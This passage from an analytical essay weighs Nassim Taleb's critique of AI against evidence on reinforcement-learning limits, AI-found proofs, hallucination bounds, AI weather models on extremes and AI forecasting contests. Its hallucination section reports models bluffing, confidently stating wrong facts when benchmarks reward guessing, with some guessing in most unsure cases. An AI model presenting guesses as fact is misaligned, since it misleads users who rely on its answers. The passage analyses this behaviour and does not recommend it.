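But the program can reward a method only after the model produces it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such training therefore only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook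 them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Two made-up problems show how this can happen. A base model solves the first in 5% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the success rate on the first to 60% and lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 30% and the base model 3.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only the first.

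Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard school-level problems that it had solved, and found a valid solution for 24 of them. Training on correct answers had also narrowed the range of solutions the models produced, which could partly support Taleb's view. But the base models could already produce the rare correct solutions, which is evidence against the idea that a model trained on ordinary text can only offer the consensus.

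Researchers dispute how far the limit extends. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side in its title. A curriculum is a sequence of problems that starts easy and gets harder. It might plausibly help because a model that has mastered the easier steps would find solutions to harder problems that it would never have sampled before. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that larger-scale training, or letting models work over many rounds with feedback, could get past the limit. The mathematics models they tested had 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also point out that random tokens would solve any problem given enough attempts, so saying that the base model could already solve a problem is meaningful only for a practical number of attempts.

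### The mathematics of 2026

Taleb told Walker that language models work in the opposite way to scientific research. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Most mathematicians already believed it, so a model could have produced "it is probably true" by repeating the consensus, but no existing text contained the proof.

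The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled it within a day, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checking programs accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein says he ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. It's hard to believe a base model would have produced this proof in any practical number of attempts.

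It was one of many results. In September, *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) listed others by OpenAI's model Astra, in fields including high-dimensional geometry, group theory and combinatorics. Taleb had allowed that a model might one day make a valuable mistake. Luck of that kind would be most useful for finding counterexamples, because a single odd object can disprove a conjecture. It would help little with a long proof, in which every step must be right.

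A defender of Taleb could reply that people supplied the exceptional part. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Credit was also at issue when OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking on the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations.

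These were also famous problems, and choosing a good question is part of research. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland disagrees with the sceptics on this point. He told Axios that Claude's earlier work on the Riemann hypothesis showed it doing interesting research beyond "specific problems that are fed into it".

AI has produced proofs faster than people have been able to explain them. When AI solved another old problem, the Jacobian conjecture, in July, the Chicago mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune (2026) that one could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide to the Riemann proof with the help of AI models. His draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. A proof that people struggle to follow is a poor example of a model reflecting what makes sense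 to them. If models only returned the consensus, one would expect a readable argument with a logical gap instead.

### When no program can check

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can't check a novel or a business plan. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Training methods give a reason to expect this gap. When a program can check answers, training can reward unusual correct ones thousands of times a day. For open-ended tasks, developers rely instead on people's preferences, which favor familiar text, or on another model trained on those preferences.

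Taleb's argument is strongest in these cases, which include his own examples of writing a book and starting a business. Many fields lie somewhere in between. A chemist can test a model's odd suggestion in the laboratory, but the test may take weeks, and a publisher learns whether an odd novel sells only after printing it. People can try fewer strange ideas when checking them is slower and more expensive.

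### An idea that everyone has

Taleb says that a business that makes sense won't make money, because other people have thought of it too. Even an excellent idea has this problem if everyone's model supplies it, so his point about competition doesn't depend on whether a language model returns the average.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a business idea and the model chooses among four equally good ones, with the probabilities in the table for a temperature of 0.5. About 533 people get the most common idea and 33 get the rarest. If each idea can earn $1 million a year, split equally among the people who have it, each person earns about $1,900 from the most common idea or about $30,000 from the rarest. Even if the rarest idea earned only a fifth as much in total, each person who had it would still earn about three times as much as each person with the most common one. Better models don't remove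 this crowding, and they may make it worse if more people trust the first answer.

Asking a language model for something unusual only partly steers it away from common answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as one that told the model to work out which metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas as a group remained similar. Taleb imagined a ChatGPT that would tell people only what makes no sense, but if everyone used it, they would soon share the same nonsensical ideas.

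This argument applies only where one person's gain depends on others not having the idea. A doctor loses nothing when a colleague's model reaches the same correct diagnosis, and a proof stays true however many people can ask for it. Even in business, the studies of how similar the answers are may overstate the danger, because they gave every model the same request. A shopkeeper can add her own sales records to the question, which her competitors don't have.

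## Rare facts, extreme events and unbounded losses

Taleb complains that language models miss exceptions, and people often restate this as a problem with "the tail". "Tail" can mean a fact that few texts mention, an event more extreme than any on record, or a loss with no typical size. Each poses a different problem for AI systems and has different workarounds.

### Facts that few texts mention

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist records 10,000 butterflies, and 1,000 of them belong to species she saw only once. The Good–Turing method estimates that about 10% of her future sightings will be of species new to her. For exactly 1,000 of her records, the species doesn't appear among the other 9,999, so a record picked at random has a 10% chance of being of a species absent from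 the rest. Her next sighting should have about the same chance of being of a new species.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing a thousand doesn't help anyone work out the next. They use the birthdays that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many the model has never seen. If 20% appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. A base model imitates the text, so it will state birthdays for these people too, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

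The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples that state a one-off fact, and E is the number of possible wrong answers, 364 for a birthday. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because whenever it isn't zero, rescaling some of the probabilities would lower the training penalty. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million, so it gets close to 20% only with a lot of training text.

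Fat tails do matter here, because writers mention a few people constantly and most people hardly ever. If mentions per person follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.9, and the supply of obscure people is nearly unlimited, the share of mentions that concern someone not mentioned before shrinks only as N^(−0.1), where N is the total number of mentions. Halving that share takes about 1,000 times as much text.

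This is the best support for Taleb's claim that ChatGPT goes wrong "by construction", but it doesn't explain his own example of Carathéodory. In that case there was a pattern, since Greek names usually go with Greece, but it was misleading.

### Admitting ignorance

Kalai and colleagues say that such errors are inevitable only for base models. They describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, responds "I don't know" to everything else, and never makes a mistake. The bound allows this because the program abstains far more often than the writers of the training text did, which makes δ large. The singleton bound also assumes that a model relies only on its training examples, so a model can avoid it by looking facts up, provided the source contains the fact and the model reads it correctly. When a search finds nothing, the model must again abstain or guess.

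Models still guess partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 90%, the deduction is nine points, so a model with exactly 90% confidence gains nothing on average by answering, and a less confident one loses points.

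The leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, gives a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right, which also include partial answers and refusals.

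It is therefore not the chance that a given answer is false. Carbon's net score on the test, the percentage it got right minus the percentage it got wrong, is 54. Combined with the 11%, this implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly. Astra ranks second among all models for correct answers. If it got two-thirds of the questions right, it would have got about 20% wrong, so its users would get more correct answers than Carbon's but also many more false ones.

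All these models learned from text in broadly the same way, so a range from 4% to 59% suggests that bluffing depends heavily on what developers do after that training. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it happens "by construction". However, when a model refuses to answer, the user still doesn't get the fact they needed.

### Cyclones missing from the training data

A model can look up an obscure person's birthday, but it can't look up a storm that hasn't happened yet, because no record of it exists. The best evidence on such events comes from AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of from text.

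Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a direct test in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, published in PNAS. They trained several versions of the FourCastNet model on weather data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, another had no cyclones in categories 3 to 5 (the strongest), and others lacked those cyclones in just one ocean basin. Each version then forecast category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

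The version of FourCastNet trained without any strong cyclones couldn't forecast them accurately, although it was about as good as the others at ordinary global weather. Its overall accuracy didn't reveal the failure, which is very much Taleb's complaint about averages. But the versions trained without strong cyclones in one basin had some skill there, presumably because their training data included strong cyclones from another. FourCastNet could generalize from one ocean to another, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

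Newer models forecast cyclones well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones. Two were operational models, and both beat the leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But their training data included strong cyclones, so the result doesn't answer Sun and colleagues' question.

### Record-breaking heat

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) seemed to show that the problem extends to record heat, cold and wind. It compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with a model that solves the equations of the atmosphere. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and they did worse when records were broken by larger margins.

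In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) object that these models give a single forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the same weather today leads to a record 43°C next week one time in ten and to 39°C otherwise. The best single forecast is then 39.4°C. This is 3.6 degrees too low whenever the record occurs, so a study of only the record days will find only such misses. A fairer test is whether the forecaster gave the record a 10% chance.

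Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four AI systems that each produce dozens of possible forecasts. They compared these with the ensemble (a set of many forecasts) from the European weather centre's physics-based model, over land in 2022 and two to ten days ahead, using scores that penalise both false alarms and missed records. The AI systems did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time and margin. Their advantage grew with the margin for heat, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many extreme records, but shrank with the margin for wind.

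The data used to check forecasts also matters. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single-forecast models, they found that changing only this reference data could reverse the ranking. The newer result looks solid, at least for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, report that AI ensembles performed better in every region and at every lead time they considered, and measurements from weather stations agreed. Even the single-forecast models look better when all forecasts receive the same statistical correction. With that correction, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds.

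The claim that AI forecasts break down at the edge of the record now looks wrong, but these tests are easier than they sound. A record here means the highest value for one grid square in one calendar month since 1979. A record temperature for May may be ordinary in the same place in July, or in May a few hundred kilometres closer to the equator, and the models were trained on plenty of such days. Forecasting such a record is more like forecasting a strong cyclone in a different ocean from those in the data than forecasting one stronger than any in the data.

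Temperature, like height, is thin-tailed. A new heat record may exceed the old one by a few degrees but never by a factor of ten, whereas storm damage can reach ten times the previous record.

### Bell-curve noise

Many programs that generate images or scientific data draw random numbers from a bell curve and transform them with a neural network. Jaini and colleagues (2020) proved in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* that if the slope of the transformation is bounded, the output can't have a power-law tail.

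Suppose a function takes a single number as input, its slope never exceeds 10, and an input of zero gives an output of zero. An output of 50 then needs an input at least 5 standard deviations from zero, and an output of 100 needs one at least 10 away. If the inputs follow a bell curve, the second is about 4 × 10^16 times rarer than the first. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 2, it would be only four times rarer. A network made of ReLUs, which Taleb praises for handling extreme values, has a bounded slope, so it has this limit too.

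Researchers got around the theorem by changing the noise. Jaini and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a Student's t-distribution whose tail can be adjusted during training. In *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, Pandey and colleagues (2024) made a similar change to diffusion models, which turn noise into data in many small steps. These generators can produce power-law tails, but researchers still have to estimate the tail exponent from the few extremes on record, which is also the weak point of Taleb's shadow mean.

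The theorem doesn't restrict a language model, because a language model writes numbers digit by digit. Suppose that after each digit it adds another 6.9% of the time. Each tenfold increase is then 0.069 times as likely as the last, which is a power law with a tail exponent of 1.16, the value that corresponds to the 80/20 rule. Language models can therefore easily produce numbers that vary as widely as wealth or war deaths, but this doesn't show that they give those numbers the right probabilities.

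### Why a yes-or-no forecast says little about a loss

An insurer needs to know how large a loss will be as well as whether one will happen. In his book on fat tails, Taleb criticises forecasting research for treating a prediction of whether an event will happen as if it also predicted the size of the loss.

For a thin-tailed quantity, knowing that a value exceeds a high threshold nearly tells you how large it is. On a bell curve, the values beyond a threshold that one in 1,000 exceeds are on average only about 9% further from the mean than the threshold. For a power law with tail exponent α, the average of the values beyond a threshold K is Kα/(α − 1). That is about 7K when α is 1.16 and 11K when α is 1.1, however high the threshold. A forecaster can therefore judge well whether a war will kill more than a million people and still be uncertain by millions about the expected toll. Taleb says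 that under fat tails there is no typical collapse or disaster.

The probability and the payoff can move in opposite directions. Taleb uses a lognormal quantity whose mean stays fixed while its uncertainty increases. If the mean is $100 and the standard deviation of the logarithm rises from 1 to 4, the chance of exceeding $100 drops from 31% to 2%, while the part of the mean that comes from outcomes above $100 rises from $69 to $98. This is why a venture capitalist can accept very poor odds.

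Taleb uses Morgan Stanley as a cautionary example. In 2007, before the property market fell, the bank made trades to protect itself against a "collapse". The trades would make money in a mild decline but lose money in a severe one. By Taleb's account, the bank lost $10 billion even though it was right about the crisis.

Taleb doesn't extend this objection to machine learning. He points out that almost any payoff curve can be built by adding together option-shaped pieces, which are smoothed versions of the ReLU. A neural network can therefore represent the size of the gain or loss from an outcome, whereas the answer to a yes-or-no question shows only whether it happened. But even with the right curve, the expected payoff depends on how likely the extreme outcomes are.

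### What AI forecasters have shown

AI systems became very good forecasters in 2026. The Economist reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* that they took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines on the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate Metaculus contest in which ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. The professionals had won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025.

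Good Judgment disputes that language models have caught up with human forecasters. In *Not So Fast*, the firm says that in its work for clients it hasn't found the models equal to its human superforecasters, although it sells their forecasts and admits that its sample is small.

Metaculus broke down the contest from early 2026 by type of question. The bots led the professionals by 3.5 points on 21 questions that asked for a number, but trailed by 2.5 on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5 on nine multiple-choice ones. Taleb's case would be stronger if the bots were good only at yes-or-no questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

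However, the numbers being forecast had a fairly narrow range of plausible values. One example in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* is the average US price of gasoline in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon. Forecasters had no need to consider a price of $400. The questions also resolve within months, which leaves little time for a once-in-a-century loss to occur.

Contest scores may even encourage forecasters to be careless about very small probabilities. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a survey found that the practice most closely linked to success among winning bots was keeping forecasts between a set minimum and maximum. Suppose a bot with a 1% minimum forecasts 1% when the true risk is 1 in 10,000. On the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, the error adds only about 0.0001 to the expected penalty. An insurer who used the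 forecast would overestimate the expected loss a hundredfold.

Profits are closer to what Taleb wants to see. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one founder says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events. At fair odds, the chance of multiplying a stake that much is at most 1 in 57,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation if the story is true and not too many people tried. But a standard Kalshi contract pays a fixed sum, and a buyer can't lose more than the price. The profit is good evidence of skill with probabilities, but it doesn't show that the AI can judge an open-ended loss.

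There seems to be no published test of AI systems on the size of extreme losses, such as insurance claims after a catastrophe. This is partly because fat-tailed averages converge slowly. In the 80/20 case, Taleb's book says that about 10^11 observations are needed to match 30 from a bell curve, and even his definition of kappa implies hundreds of thousands. Either number is too many catastrophes to wait for in a contest. Anyone who wanted to show that human experts are good at estimating such losses would face the same obstacle.

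### The forecasters' answer

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments made superforecasters famous, and two colleagues answered Taleb in *False dichotomy alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2023). They don't think anyone has to choose between improving probability estimates and preparing for systemic risk. An expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its average size, so a better estimate of the probability helps even when the size is uncertain.

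Many decisions also have roughly fixed stakes. Taleb accepts this in cases such as predicting whether an online shopper will buy a wedding ring.

Forecasters can also ask about many thresholds instead of one. For example, the chances that a war will kill more than 10,000 people, more than 100,000 and more than a million together describe the range of losses up to the highest threshold. This is a good reply to the charge that yes-or-no questions ignore size, but it works only up to the levels the data cover. In the 80/20 case, even if a forecaster knew the exact chance of exceeding every level up to 1,000 times the minimum loss, 29% of the expected loss would be missing from the calculation, although only one loss in 3,000 would exceed the highest level.

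Taleb advises changing the payoff instead of trying to forecast better. A company that buys insurance, or a trader who buys an option instead of selling one, limits the possible loss. Once the loss is limited, a good probability estimate is much more useful, and an AI forecaster could be very helpful in deciding whether the protection is worth its price. But choosing between two courses of action requires forecasting what would happen under each. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that the experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.
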